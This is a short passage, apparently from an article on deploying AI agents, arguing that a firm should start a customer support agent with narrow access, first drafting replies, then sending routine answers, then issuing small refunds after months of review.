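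Starting with narrow access and widening it gradually is the better compromise. Nandakumara observes that companies often plan to start with broad access and restrict an agent once they understand it, "but that day rarely comes". The firm could first have the support agent draft replies for employees to send, then let it send routine answers itself, and let it issue small refunds only after reviewing how it handled several months of tickets.
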